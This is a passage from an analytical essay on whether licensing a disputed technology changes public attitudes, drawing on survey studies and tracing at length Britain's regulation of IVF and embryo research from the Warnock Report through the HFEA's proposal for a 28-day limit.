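The court may not have changed perceived norms by itself, because the ruling set off celebrations across the country and people may have drawn their conclusions from the crowds. A later case helps to separate the two explanations. In May 2022 a leaked draft showed that the court would probably end the constitutional right to abortion, which it did that June in *Dobbs v. Jackson*. Perceived support for legal abortion rose after the leak, by half as much as perceived support for same-sex marriage had risen in 2015, according to *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of Paluck's research group. It should have fallen if people simply took court decisions as evidence of what others think. The researchers think that protests and hostile news coverage outweighed the decision itself.

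Clark and colleagues surveyed people before the Supreme Court's draft abortion ruling leaked, after the leak, and after the official ruling. They also found that perceived norms moved away from the court's position. The ruling influenced views on whether abortion was constitutionally legal. But Stanford Graduate School of Business reports in *How the Supreme Court's Abortion Ruling Played* that about 60 percent of respondents supported legal abortion both before and after the ruling.

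Licensing a disputed technology could make opposition look more common if protests get more attention than the licence does. But most licensing decisions, and any protests against them, would get little attention. Many of the young adults La Capria and colleagues interviewed had never heard that the FDA was authorising e-cigarettes, and people can't infer a norm from a decision they don't know about.

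### Slower changes in people's own attitudes

Surveys covering a few months could miss a gradual change in personal opinion. *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) used about a million responses collected over 12 years from visitors to a website that measures bias. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, starting with Massachusetts in 2004, so the researchers could compare the trend in each state before and after legalisation. Antigay bias was already falling or stable before legalisation, and it fell about twice as fast afterwards.

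In the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage before the 2015 ruling, anti-gay bias instead rose immediately afterwards. In McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S.* (2019), Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, suggests that support in those states had not yet reached the point where a majority would accept the change. A law may help to improve attitudes where many people already favour it, but harden them where people feel that outsiders have imposed it.

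States legalised at different dates, which makes this better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. But the states that legalised may still have been the ones where attitudes were about to improve quickly, and Hehman accepts that the effect could run both ways. The website's visitors may also differ from the public. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites European research that found the same faster improvement after legalisation, so the pattern is less likely to be explained by something peculiar to American politics.

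These results are compatible with Tankard and Paluck's if perceived norms change first and personal attitudes follow over several years. But nobody has shown this directly, because researchers did not track the same users of the bias website through both stages.

### Getting used to a rule

People may also come to accept a policy simply because it is in force. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared attitudes in the days just before and after three political changes, on the theory that people look for the good side of whatever they have to live with. In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed the ban more favourably than people surveyed on the Tuesday before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

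Laurin asked smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would soon ban it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Smokers who were asked again after the law took effect recalled doing less of their smoking there before the ban than they had first reported, perhaps to convince themselves that they had lost little. Those asked again just before it took effect did not change their figures. In another of Laurin's studies, Americans became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his inauguration in 2017, even those who had wanted another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

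Two of these three changes were bans. People who get used to a licensed technology would presumably have got used to a ban on it too, so Laurin's results are not an argument against licensing in particular. They give opponents a reason to act early, since whichever rule takes effect first may gain some support just from being in place. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has described a similar change in attitudes as one way a first legal step makes a second easier.

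Laurin's earlier research found that people rationalise situations they feel stuck with. They might therefore rationalise a temporary licence with a fixed review date less than a permanent one, although she did not test that. Comparisons over a few days also do not show whether the effect lasts. The effect seems to vary by issue, too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, whereas the marriage ruling shifted attitudes less.

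### Cannabis on legal sale

Cannabis is a closer parallel to a licensed technology, because legalisation can create a supervised industry as well as lift a ban. Voters in Colorado and Washington approved recreational cannabis for adults in November 2012. *Association of state recreational marijuana laws with adolescent marijuana use* (Cerda, Wall and colleagues, 2017) used a national survey of school pupils to examine whether teenagers' views changed. According to Reason's *Study Suggests Legalizing Pot Increases Adolescent Use, Except When It Doesn't*, the study compared 2010 to 2012 with 2013 to 2015, and the two states with 45 others that had not legalised recreational use.

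In Washington, pupils in the eighth and tenth grades (roughly 13 to 16 years old) came to see cannabis as less harmful, and their use rose relative to pupils elsewhere. Washington's twelfth-graders showed no significant change compared with other states, and neither did pupils of any age in Colorado.

The perceived harm of marijuana also fell in states that did not legalise it, by 4.9 percent among eighth-graders and 7.2 percent among tenth-graders, according to the medical news site MDedge. Only the extra fall in Washington can therefore count as an effect of legalisation. The increase in use among Washington's eighth-graders was too small to be statistically significant by itself, but it stood out because use among eighth-graders elsewhere had fallen.

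Colorado already had a well-developed network of medical cannabis dispensaries that advertised heavily, and its pupils already saw cannabis as less harmful and used it more. Columbia University's *Shift in Some Teens' Use After Recreational Marijuana Is Legalized* gives this as the researchers' explanation for the lack of change there. If they are right, the earlier medical scheme may have normalised cannabis through shops and advertisements that teenagers saw, and the 2012 vote may have added little. A licensing scheme that restricted marketing might then have a much smaller effect on public attitudes. But with only two states to compare, other local differences could explain the contrast.

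The Washington result is some evidence against the idea that a licence affects only the uses it covers. The new law applied to adults, but views changed among teenagers, for whom cannabis remained illegal. However, the change was in how harmful they thought cannabis was, which is different from moral approval, since a pupil may think cannabis harmless and still disapprove of it.

### Applying this to technologies people don't know

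Most participants in these studies already knew about driving, marriage or cannabis, and many had firm opinions. Few people have a settled view on a new laboratory technique. If it doesn't bear on their religious or political beliefs, people might be more willing to let a licence guide what they think, and personal attitudes could then change more than they did after the marriage ruling. This would be less likely for a technology such as embryo research, which bears on religious beliefs from the start.

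Who grants the permission also matters. People can reasonably treat a vote by an elected legislature, or a referendum like those in Colorado and Washington, as evidence of public opinion. A specialist agency's decision to license one laboratory after a technical review is much weaker evidence. So if licensing changes perceived norms, it is more likely to do so when a legislature debates and passes the law that sets up the scheme than when the regulator issues each licence.

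Posner's kind of stigma, by contrast, may matter most to specialists. Scientists and investors, unlike most people, have to decide whether to build a disputed technology, and they care what colleagues will infer from their choice. A scientist who continues the work despite a ban looks like someone who disregards rules. A licence removes that risk to her reputation, whether or not the public has changed its mind.

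## How Britain licensed IVF and embryo research

People who think licensing can win acceptance for a disputed technology often cite Britain's experience with research on human embryos and with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place the resulting embryos in the womb. In February 1985 the House of Commons backed a ban on embryo research by more than three to one. In April 1990 it rejected a ban by almost two to one and chose to license the research instead. A voluntary licensing scheme operated for most of the time between the two votes. But much else happened in those five years, and the history of IVF itself differed from that of the research.

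### From the first birth to the Warnock Report

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born at Oldham General Hospital in July 1978, after years of work by Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy. In a lecture on the website of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which now regulates the field, Frank Dobson recalls that the science excited some people but many more had doubts. Others, says Dobson, who spoke on health for the Labour opposition in the 1980s, felt revulsion at what they saw as interference with nature or the will of God. Britain had no law on IVF at the time. *The changing face of IVF regulation* (2014) argues that a regulator, had one existed, might well have refused to allow such an experimental procedure.

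In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on IVF, embryo research and related techniques. Kenneth Clarke, a health minister at the time, later told MPs that there had been no wide public controversy when the committee began work (Hansard, 1990). The committee received nearly 300 submissions from organisations and people working in the field, and 695 from the public. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) examined the submissions on embryo research and found no consensus on the moral status of the embryo.

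The 1984 Warnock Report recommended that the law give the embryo some protection, that nobody handle human embryos outside the body without a licence, and that unauthorised use be a crime. A majority of the committee also wanted to allow research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, including embryos created for research.

In the 1990 debate, Clarke explained the reasoning behind the 14-day limit (Hansard). In the first days the cells are undifferentiated, so nobody can tell which will form the foetus and which the placenta, and one embryo may still become twins. At about 14 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the cells that will form the foetus can be identified. People who think an individual cannot exist before this point can accept research up to it.

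Opponents thought the 14-day limit was irrelevant, because if a human life begins at fertilisation, ending it is unacceptable at any later stage. In the Lords debate (Hansard, 1990), Lord Rawlinson described the 14 days as "14 days into life". The Archbishop of York replied that an embryo in a dish has only a potential for life, which lasts no more than a few days unless someone places the embryo in a womb. The limit did not settle this disagreement, but it gave people who were unsure of the embryo's status a definite stopping point.

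### How a ban nearly passed

The Warnock Report met a hostile reception, and many critics invoked Frankenstein. Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, then introduced a bill to prohibit embryo research. On 15 February 1985 the Commons approved it in principle by 238 votes to 66. That day, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), an MP presented a petition from more than 1,000 people in Kettering asking for a law to protect embryos. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded a week later that the vote had probably destroyed the report's chance of becoming the basis for a comprehensive law.

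Powell's bill failed because it ran out of time. Bills from individual MPs get few hours of debate, and Dobson and his allies used up as many as they could in day-long and all-night committee sittings. On 7 June 1985 a supporter tried to win unlimited time for the bill, but Hansard (1985) shows that he could not begin until 2.15 in the afternoon. The list of business in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985) shows that the House had spent most of the day arguing about a by-election. Dobson credits a very long speech by the Labour MP Dennis Skinner with finally defeating the bill.

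The government could have rescued the bill by giving it more parliamentary time. Three senior Conservatives had voted for it, but most of the cabinet had abstained, and The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) described ministers as too divided to step in. So embryo research remained legal in 1985 even though most of the MPs who voted had wanted to stop it.

### A choice between a ban and a licence

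That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority. It had no legal powers, but researchers submitted their projects to it and followed its guidelines, including the 14-day limit. In 1990 the health minister Virginia Bottomley told MPs that the government knew of no embryo research in Britain that had gone ahead without the authority's approval.

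The government consulted the public in 1986, and 70 percent of those who replied wanted an independent statutory body, as Warnock had recommended. In November 1989 it introduced a bill that, unusually, contained two versions of Clause 11, one allowing a new authority to license embryo research and the other allowing it to license only treatment and storage. Members of both Houses could vote as they wished.

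| Vote | For a ban on research | Against | Share for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, February 1985 (Powell's bill) | 238 | 66 | 78% |
| Lords, February 1990 | 80 | 234 | 25% |
| Commons, April 1990 | 193 | 364 | 35% |

After rejecting the ban, the Commons approved the clause on research licences by 362 votes to 189.

The swing between the two votes may owe as much to who voted as to MPs changing their minds. The number voting for a ban fell by only 45, while the number voting against it rose by 298. Only 304 MPs voted in 1985, compared with 557 in 1990, so at least 253 of those who voted in 1990 had not voted on Powell's bill. Some had entered Parliament at the 1987 election and others had stayed away the first time. Dobson himself says that by 1990 the supporters of research had become readier to muster their votes as well as their arguments.

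The options before MPs also changed between 1985 and 1990. In 1985 they could vote for a ban or leave the law as it was, which meant that researchers could legally do whatever they liked with embryos. Clarke told MPs in 1990 that scientists could lawfully try to clone people or cross humans with animals, and that only their own sense of responsibility stopped them. An MP alarmed by this could only vote for a ban in 1985, but could vote for licensing in 1990. Licensing might therefore have gained votes without improving anyone's opinion of embryo research, although the voting lists do not record members' reasons.

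The licence restricted research more than the existing law did. The Archbishop of York reminded the Lords that research had been going on for 20 years and that they were deciding whether to stop it. If the whole bill had failed, research would have continued with no legal limits.

### What the 1990 Act requires

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a licensing authority, the HFEA, which began work in August 1991. Nobody may create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the HFEA. Clinics need a licence for IVF, for treatment with donated sperm, eggs or embryos, and for storing sperm, eggs and embryos.

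A research licence covers a single project for a limited time. The authority may grant one only if it considers the work necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the Act. In 1990 the main purposes were better treatment for infertility, knowledge of the causes of miscarriage and of congenital disease, new contraceptives, and ways of detecting genetic or chromosomal abnormalities in embryos before they reach the womb. Parliament has since added to the list.

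The HFEA could not license researchers to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, or license anyone to put a human embryo into an animal or an animal embryo into a woman. Breaking these prohibitions was a crime, for which Clarke promised "severe penalties". For lesser failings, the HFEA can change, suspend or revoke a licence. It also inspects the places it licenses and publishes a code of practice, which it must submit to the health secretary.

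Ministers appoint the authority's members but do not decide on applications. In 1990 the Duke of Norfolk, who led the Lords campaign for a ban, proposed giving the decisions to the health secretary so that someone would answer to Parliament for them. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, replied that ministers lacked the specialist knowledge and that their proper job was to choose suitable members. The arrangement has spared ministers and MPs from ruling on individual cases, which Dobson counts as one of its merits. It may also have helped the research become routine, because a committee's decision on one laboratory attracts much less attention than a minister's would.

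### What changed between 1985 and 1990

Supporters of research used the voluntary scheme to reassure doubters. Bottomley cited its five-year record as a reason for confidence in the new authority, and others stressed that they were not proposing unrestricted research. The timing is also consistent with the scheme having helped, since it began in the year of Powell's bill and had a clean record by the second vote.

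There is less sign that voluntary licensing changed the public's mind. In October 1986, well after the scheme had started, the MP Ken Hargreaves introduced another bill to protect embryos and said there was still a "huge majority" for one in Parliament and elsewhere, according to Hansard. He was an advocate, so his word alone is weak evidence. But the Duke of Norfolk cited a Gallup poll from December 1989 in which a majority of British people opposed experiments on embryos, though he gave no percentage and did not quote the question. The Archbishop of York doubted that such polls meant much, because people stopped in the street tend to imagine fiendish doctors experimenting on screaming embryos. If the poll was roughly right, most people still opposed the research after more than four years of voluntary licensing, and Parliament approved it despite their opposition.

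Later evidence suggests that the public came to accept embryo research. In *The “special status” of the human embryo in the United Kingdom*, Jones quotes the legal scholar Emily Jackson, who wrote in 2010 that support for the research was high but that surveys consistently showed that it depended on strict regulation. In *The Embryo and the Regulator*, a speech he gave in 2024 as the HFEA's chief executive, Thompson cites evidence that a majority would accept research beyond 14 days if regulation stayed robust.

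Pollsters seem not to have asked the British public the same question before and after 1990, so nobody can say how much opinion moved or when. A shift after the Act could mean that statutory licensing made the research respectable, but several other explanations would fit equally well. People also say their support depends on regulation, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, as the polls on full approval of the Pfizer vaccine showed.

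A rival explanation is that people got used to IVF as more babies were born from it. Fortin and Abele (2015), in *Increased Length of Awareness of Assisted Reproductive Technologies Fosters Positive Attitudes*, surveyed 287 American women and found that those who had known about such treatments for longer viewed them more favourably. The link was weak, accounting for only about 4 percent of the variation in attitudes. The causation may also run the other way, if women who liked the idea took an interest sooner.

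Familiarity does explain why hardly anyone attacked IVF in the 1990 debate. The Duke of Norfolk called it a "wonderful discovery" in the speech proposing the ban on research. This gave his opponents one of their best arguments. The Archbishop said it was odd to celebrate the children and condemn the research that had made them possible, and an MP later called it illogical to keep the treatment while banning the work behind it. Both sides had accepted IVF before any statute licensed it, and that seems to have made the research somewhat more acceptable too.

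The promise of preventing genetic disease was probably more important. Robert Winston and his colleagues at Hammersmith Hospital had been developing a way to test embryos before placing them in the womb. They could identify an embryo's sex, for example, and transfer only females to a woman at risk of having a son with a disease that affects boys. Clarke said preventing genetic disease was one of the reasons people most often gave for supporting research. David Steel, a former Liberal leader, read the House an argument from the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. She said that if Parliament stopped doctors from discarding affected embryos, parents could still have an abortion later in pregnancy, which she considered worse.

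Opponents of the research tabled a motion, by Ann Winterton and eight other MPs, which noted that clinics could go on testing embryos under a treatment licence even if research became illegal (House of Commons, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill*, 1990). Clarke agreed, but as he understood Winston's position, the test would never have got so far without the research. The test had been a hope in 1985, and by 1990 MPs could hear from the doctors who were doing it. Bigg's *Anne McLaren and the Human Embryo Research Debates in Britain, 1982–1990* treats the test's development as part of how scientists built their case.

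In *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997), the sociologist Michael Mulkay gives most weight to the campaign itself, a struggle between the anti-abortion and pro-research lobbies in which research was at first widely condemned. In his account, as Hammond-Browning summarises it, scientists presented a united front that gradually won over politicians and the public, while their religious opponents became divided. The record supports his account of scientific unity and religious division. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, consulted its 2,000 fellows and heard doubts from only three. In the Lords, the bishops of London, Chester, Ripon and Winchester voted for the ban, and the Archbishop of York and the Bishop of Southwark voted against it.

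Scientists also had the advantage of choosing the words. According to *Fertile ground for debate*, a Times Higher Education review of Mulkay's book, they began calling embryos up to 14 days old "pre-embryos", a term nobody had heard before. The review adds that the government tacitly supported the scientists and delayed acting until opinion had moved in their favour.

Mulkay's explanation fits the votes better than the idea that licensing had won over the public, because the campaign targeted MPs, who seem to have changed their views before the public did. But the campaign is hard to separate from the licensing. The two bodies that set up the voluntary authority also argued publicly for research, and they could cite the authority's clean record. The delay also helped by giving the Hammersmith doctors time to produce results, and the voluntary licence probably contributed to that delay by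 making it easier for ministers to wait. The proposal for a statutory licence then gave nervous MPs an alternative to voting for a ban.

### Without a licence, and with a ban

IVF has become ordinary in the United States even though no federal body licenses clinics there as the HFEA does in Britain. This suggests that licensing is not necessary to make the treatment acceptable. Kushnir, Smith and Adashi (2022) report in *The Future of IVF* that IVF accounts for 1.9 percent of American births, compared with 1.7 percent in China, 4.1 percent in Australia and New Zealand and over 5 percent in some European countries. They attribute the differences largely to cost and insurance.

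American women, too, seem to approve of fertility treatment without needing much confidence in how it is regulated. In Fortin and Abele's survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all leaned towards approval of the treatment, with average scores between 5.4 and 6.4 on a nine-point scale. Their average confidence in its regulation was lower, between 4.4 and 5.4, where 5 is neutral. The questions on regulation did not form a very reliable measure, so the exact size of the gap means little.

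IVF did not need a national licence to become normal or gain broad approval. The treatment gave some patients the children they wanted, and their friends and relatives could see the result. British licensing may have speeded up these changes or made them less contentious, but they were well advanced before the HFEA existed.

Embryo research has no such visible beneficiaries, and the law made more difference to it. Germany restricted it in 1990, the year Britain chose to license it. The Duke of Norfolk read the Lords a summary of the German bill, which allowed IVF only to make the woman who had supplied the eggs pregnant. Nobody could create an embryo for any other purpose, or do anything to one outside the womb except for its own benefit. The bill therefore allowed IVF but ruled out the kind of research Britain licensed. The Archbishop of York thought the German policy was more dangerous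 than the British one, because doctors who could try new methods only on embryos they intended to implant would be experimenting on future children and their mothers.

The German case shows that a country can accept IVF while forbidding embryo research. It doesn't show that licensing caused people in Britain to accept the research. Germans had their own reasons for caution, and Jones notes that eugenics was especially prominent in their debate. The two countries may have passed different laws because their people already thought differently.

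There is some evidence that the lack of a trusted regulator can hold back newer kinds of work on embryos. Kushnir and colleagues blame a failure to involve the public for what they call reactionary American bans on clinical research into editing embryos' genes and replacing faulty mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. British clinicians can now replace faulty mitochondria under an HFEA licence. The explanation for the American bans is the researchers' own interpretation, and they favour the work. IVF, by contrast, became established in America with little national oversight.

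### Whether "special status" protects the embryo

The Warnock Report concluded that the human embryo should have a "special status", and politicians have repeated the phrase ever since. Jones, who wants the law to show embryos more respect, argues that the phrase does almost nothing for them and mainly serves to keep the public content. On this view, the licence legitimised embryo research because its designers meant it to. He quotes the report's explanation that strict controls were essential partly "to allay widespread anxiety". He also quotes Warnock's later writing that destroying an early embryo harmed only other people's moral feelings and not the embryo itself.

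Jones reports that by 2008 the HFEA had refused only one application for a research licence, and the applicants won on appeal. In 2005 its chair told Parliament that anyone who joined the authority had to accept embryo research. A 2006 comparison of 50 countries placed Britain among the seven most permissive. Jones also cites the 1.2 million embryos that British clinics and laboratories had destroyed or discarded by 2008, but clinics had created these for IVF, so the number reflects treatment more than research.

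The government explained the lack of refusals by saying that the HFEA works closely with researchers while they develop their projects. This is plausible, because an authority that tells scientists early what it will not accept will receive few applications it has to refuse. Jones replies that a regulator so close to the people it regulates may lose its independence. The refusal rate cannot resolve this disagreement, since it leaves out the projects that scientists dropped, changed or never proposed.

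Thompson answers that under the British system "every embryo counts" and that clinics and laboratories must account for each one. He describes a bargain in which scientists may do their work as long as the law controls it tightly. The authority even maintains that a longer limit would be compatible with embryos' special status, because researchers would get the greatest value from each one. That is a reason not to waste embryos, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks they should not be used at all. Warnock herself came to regret the language of respect, remarking that "you cannot respectfully pour something down the sink".

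The limits offered reassurance, but they also restricted research. Researchers have had to stop at 14 days, and the HFEA's request for more time suggests that some want to go further. Some opponents of the research value the system for this reason. David Alton, who voted for the ban in 1990, urged caution some twenty years later when the government proposed abolishing the HFEA. He quoted Hilaire Belloc's advice to keep hold of Nurse "for fear of finding something worse".

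## How the limits of permitted embryo work widened after licensing

Some of the limits that David Alton and other opponents of embryo research came to value have loosened since 1990. British clinics can now test embryos for over 2,000 genetic conditions, choose an embryo whose tissue matches that of a sick brother or sister, and replace faulty mitochondria. Researchers are allowed to make embryos that are part human and part animal, and the HFEA wants to double the time they can keep a human embryo. Critics of licensing see these changes as a slippery slope.

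### How one permission can lead to another

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision that a person might find appealing materially raises the chance that others will later make a second decision that she opposes. The second decision need not follow logically from the first. Even if people can easily tell the two apart, future voters, legislators and judges may not want to draw the line between them.

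Volokh's main example is a law requiring people to register their guns, which might make later confiscation more likely. Registration could lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants. It would also make confiscation easier, because the police would know which houses to search. Laws can also create interest groups. If Congress legalised marijuana sales but banned advertisements, the growing industry would probably lobby to advertise. People also often let small changes pass because they are busy, defer to experts or do not want to seem extreme, and the changes can add up to something they would have rejected at the start.

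Volokh does not set a test for each mechanism, but his descriptions suggest what to look for.

| What the first step changes | Why the second becomes likelier | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | People infer from the law that the activity is acceptable | Opinion shifts after the first step, most of all among people with no firm view |
| Costs | The necessary skills, procedures or legal powers already exist | The second step relies on them, and people stop objecting that it is too difficult |
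| Interest groups | Those who gained from the first step want more | The campaigners owe their business or jobs to the first step |
| Attention | Nobody bothers to oppose a small change | Each step passes with little debate, and people would have refused the total at the start |

Volokh expects attitudes to shift most on complex questions, where people trust the authorities and have no strong views. Embryo research is complex, but many people have religious convictions about it. He adds that a first step can also make the second less likely, for instance by rousing opponents.

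Even good evidence of a mechanism may not show whether the first step caused the second. In 1993 a health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, was concerned about children's access to cigarette machines. One of its officials denied that this was a slippery slope to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the commission enacted a ban that covered even restaurants and bars. The sequence is consistent with a slippery slope, but opinion was turning against smoking anyway. Volokh left detailed case studies out of his article because it is generally very hard to know what would have happened without the first step.

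### Testing embryos, one condition at a time

The HFEA has widened the range of embryo tests through many small decisions. Its *Approved PGT-M and PTT conditions* puts the current number of approved conditions at over 2,000. Genetic Alliance UK, a charity for people with genetic conditions, explains in *Pre-implantation genetic testing* that the HFEA must find a condition "sufficiently serious" before it allows a test. According to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 22 January 2025* (2025), the committee that decides has an independent expert's review and a report from the charity. It may approve similar conditions at the same time. It sometimes refuses applications, and in late 2024 it turned one down because there was too little data.

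Small changes could easily escape attention in this system, because Parliament does not vote on individual conditions and few people outside the families concerned would notice if another were added. Each decision also takes less work than the last, because the committee already has a procedure and earlier cases for comparison.

But the list could have grown without standards falling, since geneticists have found the causes of more diseases and learned to test for them. To find out whether standards fell, someone would have to compare the conditions the HFEA approved in the early years with those it approved recently. If the recent ones tend to start later in life or respond better to treatment, the standard has probably fallen. If they are just as severe, the list is roughly what many MPs wanted when they voted for research in 1990.

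For some conditions, clinics may also use tissue typing to choose an embryo that matches a sick child in the family, so that cells from the new baby, for example from the umbilical cord, can treat the older child. The clinic already has cells from the embryo for the disease test, so a second test adds little work. The moral difference is larger, because tissue typing selects a child partly for someone else's benefit, while testing for a disease means that the child who is born will not have it.

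The HFEA also decides which conditions qualify for tissue typing. Its minutes (HFEA, 2026) record in a single sentence that its scientific advisers had agreed to add tissue typing to the list of authorised processes. The change probably just brought the list into line with existing practice, but an outsider reading the minutes would struggle to tell whether it was a correction or a new permission.

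### Two changes that Parliament made

Parliament allowed research on human-animal embryos in 2008. Scientists can make one by putting the nucleus of a human cell into an animal's egg, which avoids using scarce human eggs. The 14-day limit applies to these embryos as well as to fully human ones. HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) describes the 2008 revision as the only update of the Act so far. The revised law is still more restrictive than the situation before 1990, when there were no rules.

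Mitochondrial donation went further, because it affects children who are born. Mitochondria have a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from its mother. A clinic can combine the parents' nuclear DNA with an egg or embryo that has a donor's healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits DNA from three people.

Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation in two stages. In 2008 it created a power to allow the treatment through regulations, which would still need its approval. The HFEA then consulted the public, and in 2015 Parliament approved the regulations, becoming the first national legislature to permit such treatment. No British clinic could legally have tried it before then, so MPs had to rely on laboratory work and experts' assessments of it. By October 2024 the Newcastle Fertility Centre was reporting on its mitochondrial work to the HFEA's scientific advisers.

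The 2008 power is the clearest example in this history of one legal step making the next easier. It meant that supporters needed approval only for the regulations and didn't have to reopen the whole Act, which the HFEA says happens rarely because parliamentary time is short. The HFEA now wants a similar power for questions such as the 14-day limit.

But Parliament knew in 2008 what the power was for, and it kept the 2015 permission narrow. The regulations name two techniques, and a clinic may not use a third even if it works better.

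### Limits that have held

British law still forbids reproductive cloning, even though permitting mitochondrial donation brought part of the necessary skill into British medicine. To clone someone, a scientist would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from that person's cells and place the resulting embryo in a womb. Clinics that offer mitochondrial donation already know how to move nuclear DNA from one egg to another. Some philosophers have defended cloning as part of people's freedom to reproduce as they choose.

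Choosing a baby's sex for social reasons would be even easier, because a clinic that can select female embryos to avoid an inherited disease would need no new equipment to do it for parents who simply want a girl. This step has required almost no extra technical work for more than 35 years, yet the law still forbids it, so making a practice easier is evidently not enough to move a legal limit.

Embryo selection by polygenic score may be harder to resist, because parents can use it to avoid disease as well as to choose traits they prefer. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate, for example, likely height or the risk of heart disease. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that American parents can already choose between embryos using predicted risks for thousands of diseases. One company, Herasight, also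 screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ.

Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, says this kind of testing is unlawful in Britain and unproven. PET, a British charity concerned with fertility and genomics, replies in a statement that the law does not require clinical proof before clinics can use a technology. It gives the example of egg freezing, which the main American professional body considered experimental until 2012. British clinics carried out at least 900 egg freezing cycles between 2010 and 2012, and 6,932 in 2023.

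PET also points out that clinics may test embryos for the wrong number of chromosomes even when the family has no inherited disease. In 2019 the HFEA's advisers rated this test red because they found a lack of evidence that it helped and some evidence that it did harm. By 2023 they had rated it green for reducing miscarriage in most fertility patients. PET's argument is a good example of how pressure for equal treatment can create a slippery slope, as Volokh describes. Once clinics may run one test on patients with no family history of disease, it is harder to explain why they may not run another.

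Thompson also says patients have no automatic right to the full raw sequence of their embryos' DNA. PET replies that people generally have a right to their own genetic data, though it accepts that British courts have not settled how far an embryo's DNA counts as the patient's. If patients do have this right, they could send the data to a company abroad for scoring, which would make the limit hard to enforce even though nobody had voted to change it.

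PET thinks the present position serves patients badly but agrees that Parliament should decide whether to change the law. The argument was still going on in November 2026, when Ilic (2026) asked in *Embryo testing* where to draw the line now that technology provides more information about embryos than is clinically useful.

### The proposal for a 28-day limit

For most of its history the 14-day limit on embryo research made no practical difference, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. Researchers first kept embryos alive for 13 days in 2016. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. Calls to extend the limit have grown since it began to restrict research, so its survival before then is weak evidence that such limits can withstand pressure.

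In November 2024 the HFEA decided to recommend a new limit of 28 days. Its scientific advisers had agreed the month before that there was a case for going beyond 14 days, though they did not recommend a number. Scientists know little about the period between 14 and 28 days, when miscarriages occur and some congenital conditions begin to develop. After 28 days, they can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations instead. A Dutch advisory body had recommended the same limit in 2023.

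HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record that "a clear majority" supported the change. Researchers would have to justify each project that went past 14 days and ask for no more time than it needed. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledges that some people oppose all embryo research, while others accept the present limit but want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further.

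The members considered earlier surveys and public discussions, but in its own consultation on law reform the HFEA had asked only whether the law should adapt more easily to new science, not whether to extend this limit. The public therefore had less say than readers might assume from a mention of consultation.

The minutes also contain some direct evidence that licensing made the extension easier. The chair told members that they were considering only the time limit, not reopening the issue of embryo research itself. Later, an official reassured a number of members by describing how the HFEA reviews applications and inspects laboratories. The 1990 decision had thus narrowed the question, and the system it created gave people a reason to accept the extension.

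The HFEA can only advise, and by June 2026 the government had still not reformed the Act. The Nuffield Council was urging the government to act and planned to publish a review of the 14-day rule that autumn. For the review, it had held a summit of more than 100 people, broadly representative of the British population, and discussions with groups that medical research often leaves out. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* reports that some members of the public also tried interactive exhibits about possible ways to govern the research.

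The HFEA has also asked for new restrictions. In January 2025 it recommended that the law regulate embryo models, which are embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, and explicitly ban placing one in a person. It also wanted the law to state clearly that clinics may not use eggs or sperm made in a laboratory, and to prevent one person from supplying both the egg and the sperm for a child.

Some of these restrictions may be temporary. Thompson told members that the ban on treatment with laboratory-made eggs and sperm should stay for now, but that a workable system for regulating such treatment should follow in due course.

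### Evidence the regulator cannot demand

To judge whether to take another step, people need to know how the last one turned out. HFEA committees consider whether a new treatment process is safe and effective before they authorise it. Any licensed clinic may then use it, and HFEA policy requires those that do to return data after two years. But the HFEA admits in *The regulation of scientific developments*, a 2022 discussion paper, that the Act does not let it set standards for the type or quality of this evidence, which is a serious weakness.

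If the data are inadequate, the HFEA may extend the two-year period and wait for more while clinics keep treating patients. It cannot require clinics to offer a new process only within a research study, and the Act does not require them to carry out long-term follow-up. Public test results justified confidence in Carpenter and colleagues' model. Without such results, patients may trust a treatment already in use more than the evidence warrants.

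Poor evidence can also contribute to a slippery slope. Volokh warns that people may misjudge the results of a first step and so find the next one more appealing. If clinics report too little data to reveal a problem, a treatment may look successful only because nobody has heard of any harm.

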